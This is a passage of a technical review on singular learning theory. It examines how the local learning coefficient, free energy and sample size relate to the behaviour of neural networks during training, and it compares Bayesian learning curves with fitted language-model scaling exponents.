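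Using the divergence also changes what the exponent means. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the ordinary LLC as the number of bits needed to get closer to the truth. With the divergence, the target is the checkpoint's own function, however poor it is, so a badly trained network and a good one can have equally many near-copies.

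We can add accuracy back as an explicit term. Scherlis and Belrose do this with a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the neighbourhood plus the number needed to encode the data using networks drawn from it. This is a sensible score for comparing checkpoints, but it does not play the same role as the free energy, because no theorem shows that a posterior or an optimizer favours the checkpoint with the lower score.

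### A slowly changing potential

Hoogland and colleagues speculate that training may have a "stably evolving equilibrium", in which the checkpoint sits at a critical point of some potential other than the population loss. The sampler would then effectively measure the LLC of that potential, which could explain why their estimates are stable away from minima.

A zero gradient at the checkpoint is too easy a requirement. The loss minus its own slope, L(w) − g·(w − w*), has one at any checkpoint, and so does the KL divergence. We can build both for a network that is nowhere near equilibrium. To support the suggestion, a potential would also have to:

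- depend on something besides the checkpoint, such as the data or the learning rate;
- keep a minimum near the moving weights for long stretches of training;
- change slowly compared with the time the weights need to settle in it;
- give nearly the same LLC estimate as the population loss, which is the function that Hoogland and colleagues actually sampled.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) construct an explicit candidate potential. They arrange the probability of each continuation given each context in a matrix, then use a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into patterns called modes. One mode in web text and other sources links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the next token "to". Dropping the weaker modes and taking the closest valid probability distribution gives a simplified version of the data. The candidate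 potential is the population loss on this simplified data. As the model learns more modes, the cutoff would move and the potential would change.

They prove that the LLC estimates for the two losses are close under certain conditions. Throughout the region the chains visit, the gradients of the two losses must differ by less than A, and the losses themselves by less than B. Apart from small corrections, and for a constant step size, the estimates then differ by at most

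t Q A / (γ/t − M) + 2tB,

where Q bounds the gradient of the loss and M bounds its curvature. With the settings they report for a language model of 6.9 billion parameters, t = 10 and γ = 300, the formula requires M to be below 30. If M is 20 and Q is 10, the bound is 10A + 20B.

The requirement M < γ/t limits the theorem to the strongly localized regime, where every curvature lies below the level at which a direction counts at half weight and the estimate behaves much like a measure of sharpness. Chen and Murfet found no curvature estimates for large transformers, and cite a value of 150 for a small image classifier. They argue that A and B should be small but do not measure them in a trained network.

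The theorem also does not help with a checkpoint where the population loss is steep. If the checkpoint is a critical point of the simplified loss, the gradient of the population loss there must be shorter than A. A small A therefore means that the checkpoint was already close to a critical point of the population loss. Chen and Murfet "do not completely resolve this point", and propose only that a checkpoint is more plausibly a minimum of the loss on the modes it has learned than of the full loss.

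The river-valley picture supplies a different candidate. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the loss c(y) + a(y)x²/2, where x is a fast direction across the valley and y a slow one along it. If x has settled into equilibrium at a noise temperature T, which grows with the learning rate, integrating it out leaves an effective free energy for y:

F(y) = c(y) + (T/2) log a(y) + constant.

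The weights are still drifting down F, so they are not at its critical point. But if we hold y fixed at its current value, the remaining potential, a(y)x²/2, has a minimum on the valley floor, and this potential changes only as fast as y does. The weights are therefore literally in an evolving equilibrium, but only in the fast directions.

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* estimates how many such directions there are in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The final loss rose linearly with the final learning rate, except at very low rates. Dividing the slope by the predicted contribution of one direction gives about 5 million directions, or 4% of the number of parameters. This estimate is rough because the calculation treats Adam as a simpler optimizer and assumes equal noise in every direction.

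The frozen potential is quadratic in each fast direction, so its learning coefficient would be about 2.5 million, half the number of fast directions. It has no degenerate minimum of the kind singular learning theory was built to describe, and it does not include the directions in which the model is still learning.

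## What sample size means when each example is seen once

In the Bayesian theory, n is the number of samples the posterior is conditioned on. Researchers who apply the theory to a network during training also use n, or "sample size", for the number of examples the optimizer has processed and for a setting of the LLC estimator. These quantities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

For example, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems. Each sequence held 16 pairs of an input x and a noisy output y, and the transformer predicted each y from the pairs before it. Every optimizer step used 1,024 new sequences.

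| Quantity | Value at the end of the run |
|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 150,000 |
| Sequences seen | 153.6 million |
| Predictions scored, at 16 per sequence | 2.5 billion |
| Sampling scale nβ in LLC estimation | 30 |

A Bayesian learner could condition on all 153.6 million sequences. The optimizer has processed the same sequences, but it keeps only its current weights and a few running averages. The number of sequences processed doesn't measure how much information from them the weights retain.

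Carroll and colleagues chose the sampling scale by trying a grid of values and taking the largest one at which the estimates were insensitive to the step size. It is not a count of data, although their table of settings calls it an "effective sample size". The usual recommendation, n/log n, would give about 8 million for this run.

The noise in y has variance 0.125, so a sequence's negative log likelihood is 64 times its average squared error, plus a constant. An ordinary posterior conditioned on one sequence would therefore multiply that average by 64, so a scale of 30 corresponds to less than half a sequence. The scale sets how finely the estimator resolves differences in loss, however long the training run is.

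### Tokens and sequences

For a language model, we also have to decide whether a sample is a token or a sequence. The log loss of a sequence is exactly the sum of the log losses of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. The misfit term in the free energy is therefore the same whichever we choose.

The complexity term does change, because counting tokens instead of sequences raises λ log n by λ log T if each sequence has T tokens. The coefficient λ stays the same, and the bounded remainder falls by λ log T, so the free energy is also unchanged. But a prediction that ignores the remainder depends on the unit. The background section compared two minima whose losses differ by 0.02 per sample and whose coefficients differ by 4, which gave a critical sample size of 1,457. If each sample is a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the same calculation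 in tokens gives about 13.4 million tokens, or 3,300 sequences.

Watanabe's theorem requires independent samples, so it is safer to count sequences than pairs or tokens. In the regression data, all 16 pairs in a sequence share one hidden vector of coefficients, called a task. A hundred sequences therefore contain 1,600 pairs but at most 100 distinct tasks. Similarly, the tokens of one document share a topic and an author. Even sequences are not fully independent when several come from the same document or from near-duplicates.

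### The free energy as a total of prediction losses

One exact identity gives n a meaning for both kinds of learner. Dividing the normalizing integral Z_n by Z_(n−1) gives the average of p(x_n|w) over the posterior after n − 1 samples, which is the Bayesian learner's prediction for the next sample. Since Z_0 = 1, multiplying these ratios together and taking the negative logarithm gives

F_n = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)), summed from i = 1 to n.

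The free energy is therefore the total log loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts each sample before seeing it. Statisticians call this the prequential ("predictive sequential") form.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, and it lands heads, heads, tails. The Bayesian learner gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 in turn. Their product is 1/12, which is also the integral of w²(1 − w) from 0 to 1, so the free energy is log 12, or about 2.48. Reordering the tosses changes the individual predictions but not the free energy.

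*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes this total as the area under a training curve, for a learner that makes exact Bayesian updates. Gradient descent can make these updates in linear models and infinitely wide networks.

An ordinary single-epoch run also has a total of this kind. The software computes the loss on each new batch before using that batch to change the weights, so every training loss is a loss on unseen data. Adding these losses gives the cumulative online loss,

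C_n = −Σ log p(x_i | w_i),

where w_i stands for the weights just before the batch that contains x_i. In later epochs the weights have already been fitted to the examples, so the identity applies only to the first pass.

Both totals are code lengths. A log loss is the length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) of the shortest code for an outcome under the predicted probabilities. A receiver who has the starting weights and the training program can reproduce each prediction, decode the next batch, and update the weights the same way. We can therefore compare C_n with F_n at the same n without assuming that the optimizer samples from a posterior.

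The earlier one-parameter model, which estimates the mean of a normal distribution, shows how different the totals can be. The table gives each learner's expected code length after a million samples, minus that of a learner who knew the mean. Both online learners start at the true mean, w = 0, and the Bayesian learner's prior has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Learner | Extra code length |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 6.4 nats |
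| Online, learning rate 1/i at sample i | 7.2 nats |
| Online, constant learning rate 0.01 | 2,500 nats |

With a learning rate of 1/i, w is the running average of the data, and its extra code length grows as ½ log n, like the Bayesian learner's. With a constant learning rate, w keeps fluctuating around zero, and the extra length grows in proportion to n. All three learners share the same model and therefore the same λ, so the λ log n penalty depends on how a learner uses its data as well as on the geometry of the loss.

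If w is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the model with parameter w, no online learner has a shorter expected code than the Bayesian learner, and a learner's chance of beating F_n by more than 10 nats is at most 1 in 22,000. This guarantee does not extend to pretraining, because human text does not come from a transformer with random weights. We can read C_n off a language model's training log, but we have no practical way to compute F_n, so we can't check which is smaller.

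A shorter total code doesn't always mean a better final model. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a model that needs more steps to converge can still have the lower free energy if its first predictions are better. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that broadening the prior beyond a certain width barely changes the predictions after training but makes the free energy much worse.

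In the normal model, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 adds about 4.6 nats, almost all of it in the first few predictions. An online learner's starting weights have a similar effect, so two runs with different values of C_n may differ mainly in their first steps. The increase in F_n from one sample to the next is more informative about the current state of learning, and the next section uses it to derive a learning curve.

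### Whether single-epoch training makes Bayesian inference unnecessary

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that ordinary training and Bayesian inference pursue the same objective when each example appears once. The argument has four steps:

1. Training for many epochs minimizes the empirical loss. A flexible enough network does this by giving probability 1 to every answer in the training data, so it becomes overconfident.
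2. A Bayesian learner does not know the true distribution, so it averages the population loss over its posterior. The prediction that minimizes this average is the Bayesian model average, which weights every model's prediction by its posterior probability.
3. In a single epoch, the next batch is independent of the current weights, given the true distribution. The batch loss and its gradient are therefore unbiased estimates of the population loss and its gradient. This fails in later epochs, because the weights already depend on the examples.
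4. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent therefore finds a local minimum of the population loss, which is the quantity the Bayesian learner was trying to minimize.

Aitchison concludes that there is no good reason to expect Bayesian inference to reduce overfitting or improve calibration in single-epoch pretraining. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.) In support, Aitchison cites OpenAI's report that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated.

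The third step is correct and explains why overfitting is less of a problem in pretraining. The fourth may need more data than a fixed run provides, because smaller steps take longer. If we start the normal model at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.000001, the expected value of w after a million samples is still 0.37, whereas the posterior is concentrated within a few thousandths of zero. With a rate of 0.01, w gets close to zero quickly but keeps fluctuating around it. Both learners follow unbiased gradients of the same loss, but this does not give them the posterior's distribution or its loss at a finite n.

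The second step also allows any prediction, whereas gradient descent must produce a single setting of the weights. The average of many networks' predictions usually doesn't match the prediction of any single network in the family. The two objectives agree in the limit where the posterior concentrates on the true distribution, but before that the Bayesian learner minimizes an average over the distributions that might be true.

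Aitchison's conclusion covers only overfitting and calibration, and he acknowledges that a short run that starts overfitted can stay that way. He also recommends faster optimizers, perhaps Bayesian-inspired ones, to lose less from seeing each example only once. That advice makes sense only if learners with the same objective can learn different amounts from the same n samples. The argument gives no reason to expect the weights to follow the posterior, or the free energy to determine which solution training finds.

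### Fresh and repeated images

If a network sees 50,000 images 100 times each, its sample size could be counted as 50,000 or 5 million. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) tested how much the difference matters by training pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture, optimizer and number of steps. One classifier in each pair made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while the other made a single pass over 5 million.

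This required a very large data set, so they generated 6 million images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A separate classifier with 98.5% accuracy labeled the images. They measured the soft error, which is one minus the average probability the network gives to the correct label, and stopped both runs once the network with repeated data had a training error below 1%.

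Training on fresh data and training on repeated data gave similar soft errors across standard architectures and learning rates. In 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two errors were often within 3% of each other. A convolutional network also beat a fully connected version of itself by nearly the same margin on fresh data as on repeated data. The number of steps affected soft error much more than the number of distinct images did, as long as the network had not yet memorized its training set.

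A second experiment used real photographs of dogs and birds. Networks that made 120 passes over 10,000 photographs did about as well as networks that made just under 8 passes over 155,000. The networks trained on 155,000 photographs also reused their data, though random cropping and flipping made each repeat slightly different.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that the test log losses of networks trained on fresh and repeated data "diverge drastically" even when their soft errors match. With repeated data, the weights keep growing and the predictions become more confident, so the remaining mistakes add much more to the loss. A Bayesian calculation that counts the same 50,000 images 100 times has a similar problem, because it behaves like a posterior with β = 100, which is far too narrow. The free energy is a sum of log losses, so the close match in soft error does not justify treating repeated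 images as new samples.

There are other exceptions. The gap was larger with small training sets and without data augmentation. It was also large for a linear regression with 1,000 inputs and 20 samples, where the model could represent the truth exactly, but it stayed small for a misspecified regression with 100 samples.

The language model experiments of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, measured log loss directly. Training for too many epochs raised the loss unless weight decay was strong. A repeated token therefore helps less than a new one, and how much it helps depends on the regularization.

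### Phase transitions in sample size and in training time

Researchers who study stages in training often replace the number of samples, N, in the Bayesian theory with the number of training steps. In the podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said this is "not a theoretically justified step" in any rigorous sense. It is a prediction that Bayesian learning and neural network training are similar, which experiments can test. Murfet also said that, for test error, "the relation between N and training is unclear".

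Chen and colleagues' toy model allows a direct comparison because many of its critical points are known. The Bayesian experiments described earlier varied the data set size, n. In the training experiments, n stayed fixed at 1,000 while gradient descent passed over the data 4,500 times in batches of 20, so these runs were far from single-epoch training.

The runs started close to four-sided solutions with high loss, so that the weights would pass several critical points as the loss fell. The loss fell in steps while the LLC estimate rose, as in the Bayesian theory. The plateaus between the steps matched the losses of known critical points. Most transitions were between four-sided solutions with different biases, but one sequence went from a four-sided solution to a pentagon and then to a variant of the pentagon. In one set of runs, seven of 30 random seeds produced a transition.

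The timing of transitions during training did not match the Bayesian theory. Chen and colleagues calculate a critical sample size of about 380 for the transition from a four-sided solution to the pentagon. With 1,000 samples, their free energies favour the pentagon by roughly 500 million to one, yet the optimizer stayed near the four-sided solution for many epochs with all 1,000 samples available. The same free energies favour the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to one, but they never saw gradient descent make that transition. Chen and colleagues suggest that this transition may be very unlikely at each step, and they note that, in general, distance or a barrier of high loss can prevent a transition.

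They therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which predicts that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Training need not make every move that the posterior makes. The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, because if the second phase has lower loss and higher λ, and the smaller terms cancel, the two phases' free energies always cross at some sample size. A transition that lowers both the loss and λ would be a problem for it. Two of the observed transitions were inconclusive, because the corresponding posterior transitions would occur at sample sizes too small for the free energy formula to be reliable.

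The order of transitions provides a stricter test. If a transition lowers the loss by ΔL and raises the learning coefficient λ by Δλ, its critical sample size n satisfies n/log n = Δλ/ΔL, ignoring constant terms. If transitions during training follow the Bayesian order, each one must therefore lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The sequences Chen and colleagues observed fit this pattern, though many of the coefficients are estimates. The evidence supports a similar order of solutions in training and in Bayesian theory for this model, but not a conversion between training steps and samples.

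### A temporary solution in single-pass training

Carroll and colleagues trained their transformers on new sequences throughout, which is closer to language model pretraining. The tasks did repeat, because every sequence used one of M tasks drawn from a normal distribution before training.

A transformer can predict this data well in two ways. It can memorize the M tasks and identify which one fits the current sequence, or it can use ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the sequence alone and also works on new tasks. For any finite M, ideal memorization has the lower population loss, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

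Carroll and colleagues followed the transformers' predictions and their loss on new tasks:

| Number of tasks M | Course of training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Straight to memorization |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then to memorization |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 and above | To ridge regression, where it stays |

A trade-off between loss and complexity would produce the middle range. If memorization has lower loss but higher λ than ridge regression, the posterior favours ridge regression at small n and memorization at large n. A larger M should postpone the switch, because it narrows the loss gap and raises the λ of memorization. The loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 (about 2.6 million sequences) for M = 16 and at step 14,700 (about 15 million sequences) for M = 128.

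The researchers estimated the LLC of the fully trained transformers. The LLC of those that memorized rose with M and passed the level for ridge regression around the point where the detour began, as the explanation requires. However, it levelled off above M = 32. Some sampling chains had also not settled for the low-M transformers, whose estimates represent memorization.

This match is only qualitative, because Carroll and colleagues did not use the measured loss gaps and coefficients to calculate when each switch should happen. It is also unclear whether such a calculation should measure training by the number of sequences seen or by the sum of the learning rates. The two measures differ here because the learning rate rose linearly for the first 50,000 steps, and every switch in the middle range began during this warmup. The turning point for M = 128 came after 5.7 times as many sequences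 as for M = 16, but the learning rates summed up to that point were about 33 times as large.

The estimates made during training are less clear. For some smaller mid-range values of M, the LLC estimate jumped upwards around the time of the switch. For larger values it jumped little or not at all, and near the end of training it fell for every M.

The Bayesian account also makes a prediction that failed. With enough samples, the posterior should abandon ridge regression for every finite M, but the transformers with M of 362 or more never did. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations:

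- The transformer may be too small to memorize that many tasks accurately. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, which gives this some support.
- Training may have been too short. But near the threshold, the loss on new tasks was lowest at around step 30,000, with 120,000 steps still to go.
- The network may have lost its ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with the general fall in the LLC estimate, and Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights shrink towards zero at a similar stage in a related transformer. Later steps would then add less to what Carroll and colleagues call the "effective amount of samples".
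- Training may simply not follow the Bayesian posterior.

They do not choose between the explanations. If the third is right, no fixed conversion from steps to n can work, because a sequence seen late in training counts for less than one seen early.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also models pretraining as a Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity, in which simple, general solutions come first and complex, better-fitting ones come later. It argues that the model's predictive success is evidence that the model describes training faithfully. That success is evidence for the trade-off, but other learning processes could produce solutions in the same order.

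### The opposing staircases problem

Chen and colleagues use "opposing staircases" to describe a loss that falls in steps while the LLC estimate rises. In 2026, Levine gave the same name to the open problem of proving or refuting this pattern in deep linear networks, whose training dynamics have exact solutions.

Such a network learns the patterns, or modes, that link its inputs to its outputs. Each has a strength s, a singular value of the correlation matrix between them. In a two-layer network with small, balanced starting weights that line up with the modes, the learned amount a of each mode follows

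τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. It stays near zero, rises quickly, and levels off at s. Strong modes rise first, and if the rises are far enough apart, the loss falls like a staircase. Each plateau is near a saddle, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

In the Bayesian case, learning a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2 if the output noise has variance 1. The posterior includes the mode once n s²/2 exceeds Δλ log n, where Δλ is the increase in λ and we ignore smaller terms. For example, if two modes of strength 1 and 0.1 both start at a = 0.001, training half learns them at times 3.5τ and 23τ, so the weak mode takes about seven times as long. If they have the same Δλ, the posterior needs more than a hundred times as many samples to include the weak mode as the strong one. Both learners acquire the strong mode first,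 but no constant number of samples per unit of training time converts one schedule into the other. This version of training also follows the exact gradient of the population loss, so it effectively has infinite data from the start.

The other staircase is harder to define. A saddle has lower loss nearby, so the LLC does not exist there. Levine suggests a two-sided exponent as a possible replacement. It measures how fast the volume of a set of nearby parameters shrinks as ε decreases, where the set contains those whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below.

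Even the two-weight network f(x) = abx is a problem for this candidate. If the target is sx and the inputs have mean square 1, the loss is (ab − s)²/2. The origin is a saddle, and near it the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about s|ab|. The area where this difference is less than ε scales as ε log(1/ε), so the exponent of ε is 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2. The exponent therefore falls as the loss falls.

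Larger networks have a related problem. The set of parameters with the same loss as a saddle normally includes nearby points that are not critical. Around those points, the two-sided volume shrinks in proportion to ε. The exponent at a saddle therefore cannot exceed 1, so it cannot keep increasing from plateau to plateau as the network learns more modes.

Another option is to change the target, as Chen and Murfet did for language models. At each plateau, the network exactly fits a simplified target that contains only the modes learned so far, and the LLC for that target is well defined. For the two-weight network at the origin, the simplified target is zero and the loss is a²b²/2, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At the final minimum, λ is still 1/2 but m is 1, so the complexity penalty in this small case rises from ½ log n − log log n to ½ log n.

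As a first check, Levine proposes running the LLC estimator along a simulated staircase. For the two-weight network, we can predict the result from the quadratic formula given earlier. The curvatures at the origin are s and −s. If the localization strength is γ = 2ts, where t is the sampling scale, the estimate there is −1/3. At the minimum with a = b, the only nonzero curvature is 2s and the estimate is 1/4. The estimate rises because the negative curvature has disappeared, even though the two-sided exponent falls. Chen and colleagues also obtained negative estimates at their most degenerate critical points, so part of the rising staircase in their experiments could have the same cause.

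## Predicted learning curves of lambda over n and observed scaling exponents

Singular learning theory predicts how fast a Bayesian learner's loss falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. It predicts the same power of n for every model, but language models improve much more slowly than predicted.

### The Bayesian learning curve

The free energy F_n is the Bayesian learner's total log loss on n samples, so the step from F_n to F_(n+1) is its loss on the next sample. On average, F_n is n L(w*) + λ log n plus smaller terms, where w* is the best parameter in the family. Subtracting gives

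expected loss on sample n + 1 ≈ L(w*) + λ [log(n + 1) − log n] ≈ L(w*) + λ/n.

The excess loss is therefore λ/n. This subtraction is valid only if the bounded remainder changes by much less than 1/n from one sample to the next.

The coefficient λ depends on the model, but the scaling exponent is always 1, so ten times as much data should cut the excess loss to a tenth for a model of any size. The exponent is the same whether we count data in sequences or tokens. If each sequence has T tokens, an excess loss of λ/n per sequence is λ/(nT) per token, and nT is the total number of tokens.

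### Exponents fitted to language models

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the "Chinchilla" scaling law,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a fixed N, the loss approaches E + A/N^α as D grows. The data term B/D^β is therefore the excess loss, and β is the exponent to compare with 1.

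Hoffmann and colleagues reported β as 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, repeated the fit and got 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the published formula less accurate. The new fit implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, whereas their published formula implied about 70.

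Later work supports the Chinchilla guidance on dividing computation between parameters and data but does not settle the value of β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the guidance is robust. However, the growth rates in that guidance depend only on the ratio of α to β, so they would be the same if both exponents were 0.3 or both were 1. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, shows that choices made during fitting can change a study's conclusions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a "Rashomon effect", in which different formulas fit the same data about equally well.

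In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated the slope of the loss before choosing a formula, using 404 training runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The slope with respect to the number of tokens, D, shrank roughly as D^(−1.3), which corresponds to an excess loss proportional to D^(−0.3). An excess of λ/n would have a slope proportional to D^(−2). The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so there was no clear steepening towards −2.

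They also found that the Chinchilla formula is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. Their replacement is

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

On their own grid of 134 runs, this cut the average error for much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other grid, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

In the data, increasing N and D together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains combined, which requires k to be below 1. For a fixed model, the exponent is then close to kβ while data is the main limit, and rises towards β once model size becomes the main limit. An older formula by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) has the same form, but with D_c/D inside the brackets, where D_c is a constant. At a fixed model size, its excess loss eventually falls as 1/D, as λ/n does. Videau and colleagues instead fit that exponent to the data.

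### The Chinchilla model worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The fitted formulas give these values:

| | Original fit, as printed | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Data term, in nats per token | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| Reduction from ten times the data | 1.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Excess summed over all tokens, in nats | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |

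The theory predicts a tenfold reduction. It also limits the excess, because λ is at most d/2, or 35 billion. Dividing that by 1.4 trillion tokens gives a maximum of 0.025 nats per token, about a sixth of the original data term and a third of the re-fitted one.

The last row is the sum of the data term over all tokens. Each point in the Chinchilla data is the final loss of a separate run, so this total describes a learner that trains a new model before predicting each token. The theory's upper bound on this total is (d/2) log n, which is 35 billion times 28, or about 10¹² nats. The fitted total is less than a third of that.

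The excess on the latest token is too high for the formula, while the total excess is well below its ceiling. With the original fit, λ/n matches the latest excess if λ is 230 billion, but λ log n matches the total if λ is 11 billion, so no single λ can match both.

The formula λ/n fails because it is useless for the early tokens. With λ at its ceiling, it predicts an excess loss of 35,000 nats per token after a million tokens, whereas guessing uniformly among 32,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats. The bounded remainder in the free energy has to cancel this overestimate. It stays bounded as n grows, but its size can be proportional to the number of parameters, and here it would be hundreds of billions of nats. At 20 tokens per parameter, the remainder is comparable to λ log n, so the model is not in the asymptotic regime.

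### A coefficient that changes with n

A more useful quantity at finite n is the running coefficient,

λ(n) = dF/d log n,

where F is the free energy after subtracting n times the lowest loss. It equals n times the excess loss, and it approaches λ as n goes to infinity.

Take one parameter with excess loss K(w) = w⁴ + a w², where a is small and positive. This is the example that Bushnaq and colleagues used, with a in place of c². The posterior covers losses up to about 1/n, so λ(n) moves from about 1/4, the value for the quartic term, to about 1/2, the value for the quadratic term, around n = 1/a². For a = 0.01 and a flat prior, integrating numerically and ignoring sampling noise gives:

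| n | λ(n) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

The true λ is 1/2 for any positive a, but if a were one millionth, a learner would need around a trillion samples to distinguish the minimum from a quartic one.

This drift barely changes the learning curve. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, λ(n) rises by a factor of 1.4, so the excess loss falls with an average exponent of 0.93 instead of 1. An exponent of 0.28 requires λ(n) to grow as n^0.72, or by a factor of 28 over the same range. A single direction cannot produce that much growth, but the billions of directions in a network together might.

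### The objection from high dimension

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the theory's leading-order formula may be badly wrong for real networks, even if they learned by exact Bayesian updating. He accepts that the formula holds once n is large enough, but its errors at finite n can grow with the number of parameters. In the worst case, it might hold only when n is exponential in some power of that number.

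His other concern is that the theory relies on exact degeneracy. Almost any slight change to a degenerate loss, such as adding a small w² term to w⁴, makes the minimum regular, except for degeneracy that comes from symmetries built into the architecture. In the limit of infinite data, λ is then nearly the same as for a regular model. The behaviour at realistic n still resembles that of a degenerate model, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it applies only in the limit.

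Vaintrob's clearest example is a two-layer linear network that learns to factor a matrix. If some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one, the theory gives a precise free energy. But in trained networks, most of a weight matrix's singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i raised to a power between −0.3 and −0.5. These values have no gap where a cutoff would naturally go. With an exponent of −0.4, the 1,000th and 1,001st differ by 0.04%. Vaintrob reports that setting the values below some cutoff to zero and applying the theory gets even the power of n in the free energy wrong, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

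His modular addition example fails in a different way. The leading term of its free energy behaves as if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom, and the coefficient of that term is a numerical integral over the distribution of neurons, not the rational number that a singularity would give.

One reply is that every asymptotic expansion has this weakness, that physicists and statisticians still use such expansions successfully at finite n, and that only experiments can show where they work. But in the toy model of superposition, the formula located a transition correctly only when it included a constant of about 2.75, and the corresponding constant for a 70-billion-parameter model could be hundreds of billions. The neglected terms can also be calculated in some cases, as Vaintrob does, so experiments are not the only test.

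A better reply is that comparing two solutions requires only the difference between their free energies. If the neglected terms are nearly the same for both, they largely cancel, however large they are. This could justify predictions about which solution the posterior favours, but it does not help with the learning curve, which depends on how the whole free energy changes with n.

Vaintrob himself says that worst-case bounds do not prove failure in practice. He proposes calling the measured quantities by their physics names, such as free energy and heat capacity, which remain meaningful when no singularity explains the measurements.

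### Ways to get a small exponent

For a quadratic loss, each parameter direction adds about one half to λ(n) once the curvature along it exceeds γ/n, where γ is the precision of the prior. If the i-th largest curvature is proportional to i^(−1.4), the number of such directions grows as n^0.72, and the excess loss falls as n^(−0.28).

We could check this at a single checkpoint near a minimum by raising the sampling scale t. The LLC estimate should keep growing as about t^0.7 instead of levelling off. Vaintrob says that estimates fail to level off as the theory predicts, although his post gives no measurements. Counting directions alone cannot explain the Chinchilla numbers. If the prior is well matched to the problem, each direction adds at most one half to λ(n), so λ(n) cannot exceed 35 billion, but the fitted values are 230 billion and 105 billion.

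A sequence of Bayesian phase transitions can produce a larger excess, because the excess then includes the loss from patterns not yet learned. Suppose learning the k-th pattern lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.39) and raises λ by a fixed Δλ. The posterior includes the pattern once n times that reduction exceeds Δλ log n. The total loss from the missing patterns then falls as (n/log n)^(−0.28).

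At 1.4 trillion tokens, the missing patterns would contribute about 70 times as much excess loss as the λ/n term from the acquired ones. The λ of the current solution would need to be only about 3 billion, well below the ceiling. This account predicts that the loss on each pattern stays flat and then drops, with the most valuable patterns first, even though the average over all patterns is smooth. It also predicts that the λ of the final solution grows roughly as D^0.7 across runs of different lengths. If the loss on each pattern instead falls gradually from the start, the account is wrong.

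**Power-law predictive information.** The exponent might also be a property of the data. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) defines predictive information as the information that past observations provide about future ones. Its rate of growth with n is the learning curve of an ideal learner.

They use simulated chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down, to illustrate how predictive information can grow with n. When only neighbours interact, with a fixed strength, the information stays constant, because the last spin contains everything useful for predicting the next. When the strength changes every 400,000 spins, it is the one number to learn, and the information grows as log n. When spins at all distances interact and all the strengths change, longer stretches reveal ever weaker interactions, and the information grows as a power of n.

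For a regular model with K parameters, predictive information grows as (K/2) log n, which gives the λ/n curve again. The power law requires prior probability to depend differently on excess loss. Suppose the prior probability of models with excess loss near ε is about exp(−B/ε^μ), which vanishes faster than any power of ε as ε approaches zero. The free energy is then roughly the minimum of nε + B/ε^μ over ε. This gives a free energy proportional to n^(μ/(μ+1)) and an excess loss proportional to n^(−1/(μ+1)). An exponent of 0.28 corresponds to μ = 2.6, and the 2024 re-fit corresponds to μ = 1.7.

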